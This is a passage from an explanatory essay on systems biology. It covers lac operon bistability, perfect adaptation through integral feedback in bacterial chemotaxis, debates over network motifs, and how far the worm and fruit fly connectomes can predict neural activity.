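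The cause is the permease, which the operon itself controls. A cell that happens to make some permease takes in more inducer, which frees the operon to make more permease. Ertugrul Ozbudak and colleagues described this in 2004 with a model that uses the same repression formula. Let x be the inducer concentration inside the cell, in units where x = 1 inactivates half the repressors. If the active share is 1/(1 + x²), the fold-change becomes (1 + x²)/(ρ + x²), where ρ is the factor by which repressors reduce expression when there is no inducer. The cell takes in inducer in proportion to its permease and loses it in proportion to x. The concentration is therefore steady when

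x = A (1 + x²) / (ρ + x²)

where A rises with the concentration of inducer outside. If ρ is 9 or less, this equation has one solution for every A, and expression rises smoothly. If ρ is greater than 9, there is a range of A with three solutions. The middle one is unstable, because a slight increase in x leads to a further increase, so cells end up in either the low state or the high one. Ozbudak and colleagues estimated that ρ was about 170. With that value, both states are possible for any A between about 26 and 84.

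Within this range, a cell's state depends on its history. Using a fluorescent protein to watch single cells, Ozbudak and colleagues found that uninduced cells needed more than about 30 micromolar of inducer to switch on, but induced cells stayed on until the concentration fell below about 3 micromolar. They also inserted extra operators, which lower ρ by drawing repressors away from the operon. With enough extra operators, the response became gradual, as the model predicts.

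A chance event starts the switch from low to high. In 2008 Paul Choi and colleagues in Sunney Xie's laboratory showed that when a repressor detaches from only one operator, there is just a small burst of expression before the loop closes again. Occasionally the repressor detaches from both, and the cell then makes hundreds of permeases before a repressor returns, enough to switch it to the high state. Schrödinger had pointed out that averages are unreliable when molecules are few, and here a single molecule can determine the behavior of a cell and its descendants.

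It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Ozbudak and colleagues did not see the two states when they used lactose instead of an artificial inducer. Cells digest lactose with β-galactosidase, so making more of the enzyme also removes the source of the signal.

### From *E. coli* to the elephant

Monod liked to say that what is true of *E. coli* is also true of the elephant. According to Phillips and colleagues, he and Jacob suspected that all genes were controlled by repressors and operators. Researchers who explain a single circuit in a neural network similarly hope that their explanation will apply to other circuits.

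Parts of the account do apply beyond the lac operon. Razo-Mejia and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 100 *E. coli* genes where a repressor bound to a single site blocks polymerase. Phillips and colleagues examined 50 repressors that control such promoters and found that 65 per cent either respond to a small molecule, as the lac repressor does, or probably can. The repression formula should apply to many of these genes, but someone has to measure R and ΔE for each. The lac repressor also works in mammalian cells if researchers add its gene and put an operator beside the gene they want to control. Lewis told The Scientist that he wanted to use what biologists had learned to build "new, modern switches".

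But *E. coli* also regulates genes with similar jobs in quite different ways. Its genes for digesting another sugar, arabinose, depend on a protein called AraC. Without arabinose, AraC binds two distant sites, loops the DNA and represses the genes, but when arabinose is present it binds near the start of transcription and activates them. Even the lac operon's logic is easy to change. Mayo, Setty and colleagues (2006), in *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene*, measured how the operon's expression depends on its two signals, and found a response between "both are needed" and "either will do". Changing a few bases in the binding sites was enough to make the response clearly one or the other, or to make the operon respond to only one signal.

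The elephant's genes differ more from the lac operon. Animal DNA is wound around proteins called histones, which hinder transcription, so a typical gene needs activators to turn it on rather than a repressor to turn it off. Several transcription factors usually act together, and their binding sites may be far from the gene. One site that controls limb development in mammals is nearly a million base pairs from its gene. Animal cells also spend energy moving histones, so there is less reason to expect an equilibrium calculation to work. Monod was right that proteins control genes by binding to particular DNA sequences in both E. coli and elephants, but we cannot infer from this which proteins control a given elephant gene, or how.

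Biologists do not know how most *E. coli* genes are regulated. *Systematic approach for dissecting the molecular mechanisms of transcriptional regulation in bacteria* (Belliveau, Barnes and colleagues, 2018) opens by acknowledging that we do not know how the genes in sequenced genomes are regulated. Phillips and colleagues put the share of *E. coli* operons with no known regulation at 67 per cent, and *Deciphering the regulatory genome of Escherichia coli* (Ireland, Beeler and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of promoters at about 65 per cent. The newest figure, from *The Environment-Dependent Regulatory Landscape of the E. coli Genome* (Röschinger, Lee and colleagues, 2025), is roughly 60 per cent of genes. These figures do not show steady progress, because one counts operons, one promoters and one genes. Some of the genes may have no regulation, though Phillips and colleagues think ignorance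 is the likelier explanation for many. For about 35 per cent of genes, biologists also lack good evidence of what the product does.

Reg-Seq speeds up the search by studying many promoters at once. Researchers make over a thousand altered versions of each promoter and attach a short DNA barcode to every version. They grow the bacteria and count the barcodes in the RNA. A base probably belongs to a site for an activator or for polymerase if changing it tends to lower expression, and to a repressor's site if changing it tends to raise expression. Finally, the researchers use DNA containing the suspected site to pull the protein that binds it out of broken cells. Ireland and colleagues applied Reg-Seq to 113 genes, and their results included the known CRP site at the lac promoter.

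Röschinger and colleagues grew bacteria with altered promoters for 104 genes in 39 conditions. The conditions matter because a site has no visible effect unless its protein is active. The activating sites for the arabinose genes, for example, showed up only when the bacteria grew on arabinose. Identifying the proteins was harder than finding the sites, partly because breaking a cell open can destroy the conditions under which a protein binds. They describe in detail a group of eight little-studied genes or operons. Seven had likely binding sites, and several of those had more than one, but they could name the protein for only four sites.

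## Bacterial chemotaxis and network motifs: the search for design principles

Even if biologists knew which proteins control each gene in *E. coli*, they would still have to find out whether the circuits have anything in common. Around 2000, researchers who called their field systems biology began to look for design principles, rules that relate a circuit's wiring to its behaviour regardless of which molecules it is made of.

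The leaders of the field took somewhat different approaches. Leroy Hood, a biologist who had helped develop the automated DNA sequencer, co-founded the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle in 2000 and emphasized measuring all of a cell's genes and proteins together. Hiroaki Kitano, a computer scientist at Sony in Tokyo, borrowed ideas from engineering. Stanislas Leibler and Uri Alon had trained as physicists and preferred small circuits whose behavior they could both calculate and test.

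Kitano (2002), in *Systems Biology*, compared a complete list of genes and proteins to a list of an aeroplane's parts, and a diagram of their interactions to a road map that shows no traffic. He wanted biologists to learn how cellular networks are structured, how they behave over time, how to control them and how to design new ones. He hoped that comparing many circuits might produce a "periodic table" of them. He was especially interested in robustness, a system's ability to maintain a function when its parts or parameters vary. One of his main examples was chemotaxis, the way bacteria steer towards food.

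### How bacteria adapt to a constant signal

*E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that leave it pointing in a random direction. As Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains, the cell is too small to compare the concentration of an attractant, such as food, at its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time. While the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often. Runs towards the food therefore last longer than runs away from it, so the cell gradually gets closer.

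Receptors on the cell's surface detect the attractant. When a receptor is active, the enzyme attached to it, CheA, passes phosphate groups to a protein called CheY. CheY then binds to the motors that drive the cell's flagella (its rotating tails) and causes a tumble. Attractant makes the receptors less active, so the cell tumbles less.

When a bacterium reaches a rich patch, it tumbles less, but within minutes its tumbling frequency returns to the earlier value, although the attractant is still there. Without this return, the bacterium would almost stop tumbling and could not respond to a further rise in attractant. Biologists call the return adaptation, or perfect adaptation if it is exact. *E. coli* adapts in this way over a 100,000-fold range of concentrations.

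The cell adapts by modifying its receptors. The enzyme CheR attaches methyl groups, which are small chemical tags that make a receptor more active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Let m be the number of methyl groups on all the receptors and A the number of active receptors. Suppose that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate, VR. This is plausible because a cell has only about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes, so CheR never runs out of work. Suppose also that CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors, at a rate VB for each. Then

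dm/dt = VR − VB·A

and m stops changing only when

A = VR/VB

The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula, so the number of active receptors always returns to the same value.

In an invented example, A = m − L, where L is the effect of the attractant, and VR/VB = 10. If L is 5, m settles at 15. When L jumps to 8, A drops from 10 to 7. CheB now removes fewer methyl groups than CheR adds, so m climbs until it reaches 18 and A returns to 10.

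This works only because CheB does not act on inactive receptors. If it removed methyl groups from all receptors at the same rate, the equation would be dm/dt = VR − VB·m. In the example, m would settle at 10 whatever the value of L, so the jump in L from 5 to 8 would lower A from 5 to 2, and A would stay there. If CheB acted on both kinds of receptor but at different rates, a cell with exactly the right amounts of CheR and CheB could still adapt perfectly to one change in concentration, but not to others.

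### Testing the model in simulations and in cells

Naama Barkai and Leibler proposed in 1997 that perfect adaptation comes from the structure of this network and needs no fine-tuning. In their model, each receptor had several sites for methyl groups, which made the model too complicated to solve by hand, so they ran thousands of simulations with randomly altered parameters. They measured the total alteration by multiplying the factors by which the parameters had changed. For example, doubling or halving each of ten parameters counts as a total change of about a thousandfold (2¹⁰). According to Biocircuits, adaptation could remain fairly exact even when the total change was ten-thousandfold or more, but the time it took varied considerably. *Data-driven quantification of robustness and sensitivity of cell signaling networks* (2013) compares their model with an older one that adapts robustly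 only in a small region of its parameter space.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested the idea in living cells. They engineered *E. coli* so that the inducer IPTG controlled how much CheR the cells made, and filmed the cells before and after adding a saturating dose of attractant. The table gives some of their results, as digitised by Biocircuits. A precision of 1 means that the cells tumbled as often after adapting as they did before the dose.

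| CheR, relative to normal cells | Tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 22 | 1.13 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 2.2 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 3.3 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 5.7 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.98 |

Biocircuits describes CheR levels as varying about a hundredfold, but in the data it reproduces, levels in cells with any CheR vary only about fifteenfold. Over that range, the tumbling frequency more than tripled and the adaptation time fell from 22 minutes to 1 minute, while precision stayed within about 20 per cent of 1 and showed no clear trend.

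The equation also accounts for the adaptation times. A saturating dose turns off nearly all the receptors, so A is close to zero at first and m grows at the rate VR. The time to add a given number of methyl groups should then be inversely proportional to the amount of CheR. The measured time multiplied by the relative CheR level is in fact nearly constant, between 9 and 11 minutes, for CheR levels up to about three times normal.

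Real adaptation is less exact than the equation suggests. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* reports that adaptation became less precise as the stimulus grew stronger, for every attractant tested. This is partly because each receptor has only a few sites for methyl groups, and m can no longer rise once these are full. Keegstra et al., in *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network*, also found that signalling inside individual cells fluctuates widely over time, so a constant value of A describes an average.

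### Integral feedback

Engineers already used controllers that work in the same way. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that Barkai and Leibler's model contains one. Write A₀ for the value VR/VB to which the system returns. The equation for m becomes

dm/dt = −VB (A − A₀)

so that

m(t) = m(0) − VB ∫ (A − A₀) dt

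The number of methyl groups is thus a running total, or integral, of past errors. The cell uses this total to correct A.

Cruise control shows why the integral matters. If the controller adds power only in proportion to how far the car is below the set speed, the car has to stay a little too slow for as long as a hill lasts, because without a shortfall there would be no extra power. An integral controller keeps adding power while there is any shortfall and retains it once the shortfall has gone, so the car can return to exactly the set speed on any steady slope.

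Yi and colleagues also argued that some form of integral control is necessary for robust perfect adaptation. If so, anyone who finds such adaptation in another organism knows what kind of mechanism to look for. In 2009 Dale Muzzey and colleagues applied this reasoning to yeast. In salty surroundings yeast cells lose water, and a protein called Hog1 moves into the nucleus. As the cells recover, the amount of Hog1 there returns to its original level. Muzzey and colleagues inferred that some step must act as an integrator, and their experiments pointed to the production of glycerol, a small molecule that helps the cell draw water back in.

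Also in 2009, Wenzhe Ma and colleagues looked for every way a network of three enzymes could adapt. They simulated 16,038 networks and found 395 that could adapt robustly. All of these contained either a negative feedback loop with an integrator or an arrangement in which the signal affects the output by two opposing routes. In 2018, Robyn Araujo and Lance Liotta extended this kind of result to networks of any size.

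The theorems concern perfect adaptation, so they apply less strictly to real cells. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell. A strong enough proportional controller also comes close to the set value, so near-perfect adaptation does not prove that a cell contains an integrator.

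### Finding motifs in a whole network

Biologists had already singled out the chemotaxis circuit. Alon's group next tried to find important circuits by counting how often wiring patterns occur. In 2002 Shai Shen-Orr and colleagues assembled the known regulatory connections in *E. coli* and searched for small patterns that occur more often there than in randomised networks of the same kind. They called these patterns network motifs.

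To randomise a network, one picks two connections, say A to B and C to D, and swaps their targets, so that A regulates D and C regulates B. After many swaps the arrangement is random, but each gene still has the same number of regulators and targets. Shen-Orr and colleagues compared the real network with 1,000 randomised ones.

In a feed-forward loop, a transcription factor X regulates the gene for a second transcription factor, Y, and both regulate a gene Z. In a bi-fan, two transcription factors both regulate the same two genes. Later in 2002, Ron Milo and colleagues gave these counts for *E. coli* and yeast:

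| Network | Pattern | Real network | Randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, 519 connections | Feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 |
| *E. coli*, 519 connections | Bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 |
| Yeast, 1,052 connections | Feed-forward loop | 70 | 11 ± 4 |
| Yeast, 1,052 connections | Bi-fan | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 |

Many researchers thought these patterns were standard components that evolution had selected for their functions. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth later used motifs to argue that evolved systems are understandable. The feed-forward loop is the best test of whether evolution selected motifs for their functions, because Alon's group worked out a function for it and looked for that function in living cells.

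### How a feed-forward loop ignores brief signals

Consider a loop in which X activates Y, and the cell makes Z only if X is active *and* there is enough Y. A signal activates X at time zero. The cell then makes Y at a rate β and loses it at a rate αY. The losses, as Alon explains in *Network motifs*, include dilution as the cell grows as well as breakdown. If there was no Y at the start,

Y(t) = Yₘ (1 − e^(−αt)), where Yₘ = β/α

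Production of Z begins when Y reaches a threshold K, after a delay of

T = (1/α) ln [1/(1 − K/Yₘ)]

Suppose the cells divide every 40 minutes and lose Y only through dilution, so that α = ln 2/40 per minute. The delay is then about 17 minutes if K is a quarter of Yₘ, and 40 minutes if it is half. A signal shorter than the delay produces no Z. The loop does not delay switching off, because when a longer signal ends, X becomes inactive and production of Z stops at once, even though plenty of Y remains.

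In 2003 Shmoolik Mangan, Alon Zaslaver and Alon looked for this behaviour in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest arabinose. Here the activator CRP is X, AraC is Y, and the signal is cyclic AMP, which rises when glucose is scarce. They compared these genes with the lac operon, which CRP activates without an intermediate. They attached a gene for a fluorescent protein to each system's promoter, supplied the sugars or inducers that both systems need, and changed the level of cyclic AMP. The arabinose genes switched on about 20 minutes later than the lac operon, but switched off without any extra delay. Cyclic AMP can also rise briefly when cells move from one growth condition to another. Such a rise lasts about as long as the delay, so a cell with the loop would not start making enzymes in response to it.

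### Do motifs reveal function?

Whether a motif's count is surprising depends on the randomised networks used for comparison. In 2004 Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues built a toy network whose nodes connected mainly to nearby nodes. It contained many more feed-forward loops than its randomised versions, although nobody had selected for them. The loops arose because two neighbours of the same node are often neighbours of each other, which produces triangles.

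Alon's group replied that proximity alone gives the wrong mixture of triangles. Each of a triangle's three connections can point either way, which makes eight arrangements. Six are feed-forward loops and two are feedback loops, in which the connections run in a circle. If directions were random, we would expect one feedback loop for every three feed-forward loops. But Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, show that three-node feedback loops are suppressed in a worm's nervous system and in three other biological networks, while feed-forward loops are common. Distance also seems less important for transcription factors, which can diffuse through a bacterium.

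Given the reply, geometry is unlikely to explain the feed-forward loops, but the choice of comparison still affects which motifs stand out. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) note in *Network motifs* that the bi-fan became the most prevalent motif in both *E. coli* and yeast when researchers allowed for physical separation.

Ingram and colleagues objected instead that a motif's wiring does not determine what it does. They modelled several variants of the bi-fan with about 30 equations each and the same rate constants. One variant passed its two inputs on as separate outputs. In another, a gene needed both inputs, and in a third, either was enough. The same ambiguity affects the feed-forward loop. If either X or Y is enough to switch on Z, the loop delays switching Z off rather than on. Alon's group found such a loop in the genes for *E. coli*'s flagella.

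Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, generalized the objection. They treated genes as either on or off and examined all 16,777,216 possible circuits of three genes, which have 104 different wiring patterns. They defined a function as one or more pairs, each made up of a starting state and the steady state it leads to. The number of functions a wiring pattern could perform ranged from 12 to 28,990, and the feed-forward loop could perform 64.

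This is weaker evidence against the feed-forward loop than it appears. Three genes have eight possible states, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of starting and final states. Three unconnected genes can perform the same 64 functions, so this definition of a function cannot distinguish a feed-forward loop from no circuit at all. Payne and Wagner acknowledge that their model leaves out the rates at which proteins accumulate and disappear, and so cannot represent a delay.

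Ahnert and Fink used the same kind of model but asked how a circuit moves between states. They found that a feed-forward loop always settles into a single steady state, wherever it starts. A three-gene feedback loop can have several final states, or cycle through states without settling. Across the 13 connected three-node patterns without self-regulation, those with simpler dynamics tended to be more common in real networks. Wiring therefore limits what a circuit can do, but predicting which of the remaining behaviours will occur also requires knowing the strengths of the connections and how each gene combines its inputs.

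A motif's usefulness may not be why it became common. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch argued in 2007 that mutation and chance can produce complex regulatory networks without selection for their wiring. Binding sites for transcription factors are short, so mutations create and destroy them often, and some of the resulting connections will form motifs. Payne and Wagner describe mixed evidence from simulations. In one, selection for oscillating gene expression made bi-fans more common, but requiring networks to reproduce the gene expression that gives rise to a plant's flower organs had almost no effect on motifs.

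Kun Xiong, Joanna Masel and colleagues tested Alon's explanation more directly in 2019. They simulated the evolution of gene networks, with realistic mutations and random fluctuations in gene expression. Feed-forward loops evolved readily when the simulated cells benefited from ignoring brief signals, but not in control simulations without that benefit. A four-gene circuit also evolved to do the same job, and only that circuit evolved when the noise came from inside the cell. These results support Alon's explanation as a possibility, but they don't show how the 40 loops in *E. coli* arose. Lynch's argument also doesn't undermine the result of the arabinose experiment, because the delay exists however the wiring evolved.

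### Which principles predict behaviour or guide design

Integral feedback has held up best. In models of chemotaxis, receptor activity over a certain range depends on m − ln L, where L is now the attractant concentration and m is in suitable units. Multiplying every concentration by ten adds ln 10 to ln L at every moment, and adaptation adds the same amount to m. A cell should therefore respond the same way to a rise from 1 to 2 as to a rise from 10 to 20. Oren Shoval and colleagues predicted this in 2010, and Milena Lazova and colleagues confirmed it in *E. coli* the following year.

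Most bacteria have more complicated chemotaxis networks than *E. coli*, with several versions of its proteins, as Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) point out in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* derives the same response to relative changes for one of these bacteria, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*. But the derivation assumes integral feedback, so biologists still have to establish the wiring before they can use the principle.

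Integral feedback has also helped engineers to build new circuits. In 2016 Corentin Briat, Ankit Gupta and Mustafa Khammash designed a controller from two molecules, Z₁ and Z₂, that bind and inactivate each other. The cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate μ and Z₂ at a rate θY, where Y is the amount of the protein to be controlled. Z₁ increases production of Y. Binding removes one molecule of each kind and so does not affect the difference between them:

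d(Z₁ − Z₂)/dt = μ − θY

This has the same form as the equation for chemotaxis, and Y settles at μ/θ. Khammash's group at ETH Zurich built the controller in *E. coli* in 2019. It kept the chosen protein close to its set level even when the researchers made the cells break the protein down faster. Growth dilutes Z₁ and Z₂, which makes the integral leak, so adaptation in a growing cell is only approximate. The group reported a version for mammalian cells in 2022.

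Feed-forward loops have become useful to engineers as well, especially incoherent ones, in which X both activates Z and activates something that represses it. Gene therapy delivers different numbers of gene copies to different cells, and too much of the protein can be harmful. In 2025 Kasey Love, Kate Galloway and colleagues at MIT published a circuit in which the added gene also produces a microRNA, a short RNA that reduces expression of the same gene. With n copies, production is proportional to n, but so is the repression, and the amount of protein varies roughly as

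n / (1 + n/n₀)

where n₀ depends on the strength of the microRNA. When n is much larger than n₀, extra copies make little difference.

Biologists who find a motif on a map usually have to measure the strengths of its connections, which engineers building such a circuit can choose. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, a recent mathematical analysis, confirms that coherent feed-forward loops delay the response, but finds that the length of the delay, and whether it affects switching on more than switching off, depend on binding strengths and production rates. Incoherent loops speed up responses or produce pulses only for some values of these strengths and rates. *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network* divides a network of genes that helps to lay out an insect embryo's body into subcircuits. These all have the same wiring, yet they drive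 different aspects of the network's behaviour and differ in how sensitive they are to changes in their connections.

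## The worm's wiring diagram and the human genome: complete lists of parts

Alon's group searched for motifs in maps that were far from complete. When Sydney Brenner, who had helped work out the genetic code, turned to the nervous system in the early 1960s, he wanted instead to map every neuron in some animal, and every connection between them, before he tried to explain its behaviour. He did not expect the map to be enough, but he thought nobody could interpret a mutant's odd behaviour without one.

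### Choosing and mapping the worm

In a letter of June 1963, quoted in *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation and axon regeneration*, Brenner told Max Perutz that he would like to "tame a small metazoan organism" (a many-celled animal). According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), the animal had to be easy to breed and cross, behave in interesting ways, and be small enough to map with an electron microscope, since light microscopes cannot resolve the thinnest nerve fibres. Fruit flies had too many neurons, about 100,000, and slime moulds had none.

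Brenner collected small animals, some from local ponds, and his technician Nichol Thomson sliced and photographed them. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm one millimetre long, was nearly rejected because Thomson's first specimen was a larva whose tough skin spoiled the images, but an adult gave good images. Every individual has the same set of about a thousand cells, and the species breeds in three and a half days.

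The project took 15 years. Thomson cut the worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick. John White, a physics graduate, built a computer system for tracing neurons from slice to slice, but the machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory and was never good enough. He and the technician Eileen Southgate therefore did most of the work by hand on about 8,000 photographic prints. They labelled each fibre and followed it from print to print until it reached a cell body. They listed every connection twice, once for each neuron it joined, and rechecked any that appeared only once.

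White, Southgate and colleagues (1986), in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, described 302 neurons of 118 types. The neurons make about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a substance that acts on the next. They also form about 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts. This was the first connectome of a whole animal. It combined data from several worms, one of them a male, because no single series of slices covered the whole body. Emmons reports that later work with fluorescent labels found only one tracing error. But *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that the map still had a large gap in the nerve cord along the belly, and that researchers had filled it by assuming a few neurons were typical of the rest.

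### The touch circuit

A worm moves backwards when stroked on the head and forwards when stroked on the tail. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston suspected that it senses touch through a few neurons that run just under the skin and have an unusual internal structure. When they killed these cells with a laser, the worm no longer responded to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. The wiring diagram explained the direction of the response, because the touch cells in the head connect to the neurons for backward movement and those in the tail to the neurons for forward movement. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (1985), Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues traced the full circuit through six touch receptors, five pairs of intermediate neurons and 69 motor neurons, and tested the roles of these cells by killing their precursors.

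The map alone was not enough for this, because an electron micrograph does not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. For the motor neurons, biologists could find out from *Ascaris*, a parasitic worm of pigs that is a hundred times as long as *C. elegans*. Its motor neurons clearly correspond to those of *C. elegans* and are big enough to record from with electrodes.

Most of the worm's behaviour depends on a ring of neurons in the head, and the diagram showed no obvious circuits there. Emmons notes that one can get from any neuron to nearly any other in a few steps. A path on the diagram was therefore weak evidence that signals travelled along it.

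### What a wiring diagram leaves unspecified

A simple model of a neuron shows what else a prediction requires. Let Vᵢ be the voltage of neuron i. Then

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = (Eᵢ − Vᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + Iᵢ

where the sum runs over every neuron j that connects to i. Eᵢ is the neuron's resting voltage and τᵢ sets how quickly the neuron returns to it. The number of synapses from j to i is nᵢⱼ. The sign sᵢⱼ is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit, gᵢⱼ is the strength of a single synapse, and f describes how much of its signalling substance neuron j releases at a given voltage. Iᵢ covers everything that reaches the neuron by other routes, including the senses.

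The connectome gives n, but a modeller still needs E, τ, s, g, f, I and the initial voltages. Some of these change over time. Learning alters synapses, and substances that circulate when an animal is hungry or alarmed can strengthen some connections and weaken others. A circuit with the same wiring diagram can therefore behave in several ways, depending on the animal's internal state.

Neuropeptides are a particular difficulty because neurons release these short protein chains into the surrounding fluid, where they can drift to cells that the sender has no synapse with. They belong in I, but no map of synapses can include them. White and colleagues warned of this in 1986, citing evidence that some peptides act over a considerable distance.

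### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how far the map falls short. They engineered worms whose neurons fire when lit and glow when active. They held each worm still, aimed a light pulse of up to half a second at one neuron, and recorded the activity of other neurons in the head for 30 seconds before moving to the next. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of those possible in the head.

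In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many of the other pairs gave too few or too variable responses to classify, so they cannot all be counted as unconnected. But a large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse were reliably unresponsive.

A signal can also reach a neuron indirectly, so Randi and colleagues could not simply compare responses with synapse counts. They put the counts into a model much like the equation above, took the signs from data on gene expression, made common assumptions about timing, and simulated each stimulation. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have larger measured responses. To score the whole set, they used

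R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for someone who guesses the average response every time. The wiring-based predictions scored below zero, even after Randi and colleagues multiplied them all by the best single factor. This sounds worse than it is. The method forces a predicted response of zero to mean a measured response of zero, and under that constraint a weak but real association can still give a negative score. It is nevertheless a poor result for the best-mapped nervous system in the world.

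When Randi and colleagues kept the wiring fixed but fitted the signs and strengths of the connections to their own measurements, agreement improved but was still poor. They then repeated the experiment in mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides and certain other substances. These worms matched the wiring diagram somewhat better than normal worms did, as one would expect if some of the signals carried by these substances bypass the synapses. A neuron called RID has few outgoing synapses, all weak, yet stimulating it in normal worms strongly activated three kinds of neuron that the model had predicted would not respond. In the mutants these responses were weaker or absent. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only by signals that bypass the synapses, and think there are probably more.

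The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. But the engineered worms crawled at about a fifth of the usual speed or less, even before Randi and colleagues immobilised them. Some of the disagreement may come from the model's assumptions about timing rather than from the wiring diagram.

Biologists are now adding information that the wiring diagram lacks. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped which neurons could signal to which by neuropeptide, and Wang, Vidal and colleagues (2024), in *A neurotransmitter atlas of C. elegans males and hermaphrodites*, catalogued the neurotransmitters used at synapses. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, simulates a core set of neurons behind forward and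 backward crawling and compares their responses to stimulation with Randi and colleagues' map. Without stimulation, the simulated neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement, a bias researchers have also found in the real network. Because the model also draws on data beyond the wiring, its success does not show that the wiring alone is enough to reproduce the neurons' activity.

### Two fly models that made good predictions

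Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, had more success modeling the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of a type are alike, that the same wiring repeats across the eye, and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. This left 734 unknown numbers: a resting voltage and a time constant for each type of neuron, and a strength per synapse for each kind of connection.

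They had no recordings of neural activity to fit these numbers to, so they used gradient descent to train the model to work out the direction and speed of movement in film clips, a task that the real circuit is thought to perform. They did this 50 times from different starting points and compared the models with findings from 26 earlier experimental studies. Experimenters had established whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more to light or to darkness, and the median prediction of the ten best models was right for all 32. These models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, called T4 and T5.

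Both the wiring and the task were necessary. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknowns, models still predicted most preferences for light or darkness but did badly on preferences for direction of motion. Even the trained models differed from one another. In real flies, one subtype of T4 responds to upward movement. Some of the 50 models predicted this, others predicted a response to downward movement, and others predicted no preference. The correct group had the lowest average error on the task, but its error was less than half a per cent lower than the downward group's. In a circuit that nobody had already studied, such a small difference would be weak evidence for choosing between them. A single recording from the neuron would show which group was right, and would also fix the model's predictions for two of its input neurons.

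Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled nearly the whole of the fruit fly's central brain, about 127,000 neurons, and fitted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, which they assumed was the same everywhere. Each time a simulated neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each target in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and a target fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. They used predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases to set whether it raises or lowers the voltage, and took the other constants from earlier work.

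They tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis (its feeding tube), and one motor neuron lifts the largest segment. Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron in the model to see which would make this motor neuron fire, and then activated the same types in living flies with light:

| | Proboscis segment lifted | Not lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
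| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of 106 types, or 95 per cent. It found 10 of the 14 types that cause lifting and wrongly predicted lifting for only one other. These results are more informative than the overall score, since always predicting "no lifting" would have been right for 92 types. The model clearly depended on the map, because simulated sugar always activated the motor neuron with the real wiring but did so in only one of 100 simulations in which Shiu and colleagues had shuffled the connection strengths.

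The model missed a cell type called Phantom, probably because every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting an inhibitor, and inhibiting a neuron that is already silent changes nothing. The model also missed a type called Usnea, which appears to depend on neuropeptides, since blocking neuropeptide production in those cells had the same effect as silencing them.

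These results are compatible with those from the worm. Shiu and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about a strong pathway from taste to muscle, and warned that their absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. Randi and colleagues asked how large the response was in every pair of neurons they could measure. The worm's wiring diagram had also given good predictions for a short pathway, the one from touch to muscle.

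Sparse wiring may help too. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover each unit's activity from the task and a list of which units were connected. The typical correlation between the recovered and true activity was 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when four-fifths did. When they also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases.

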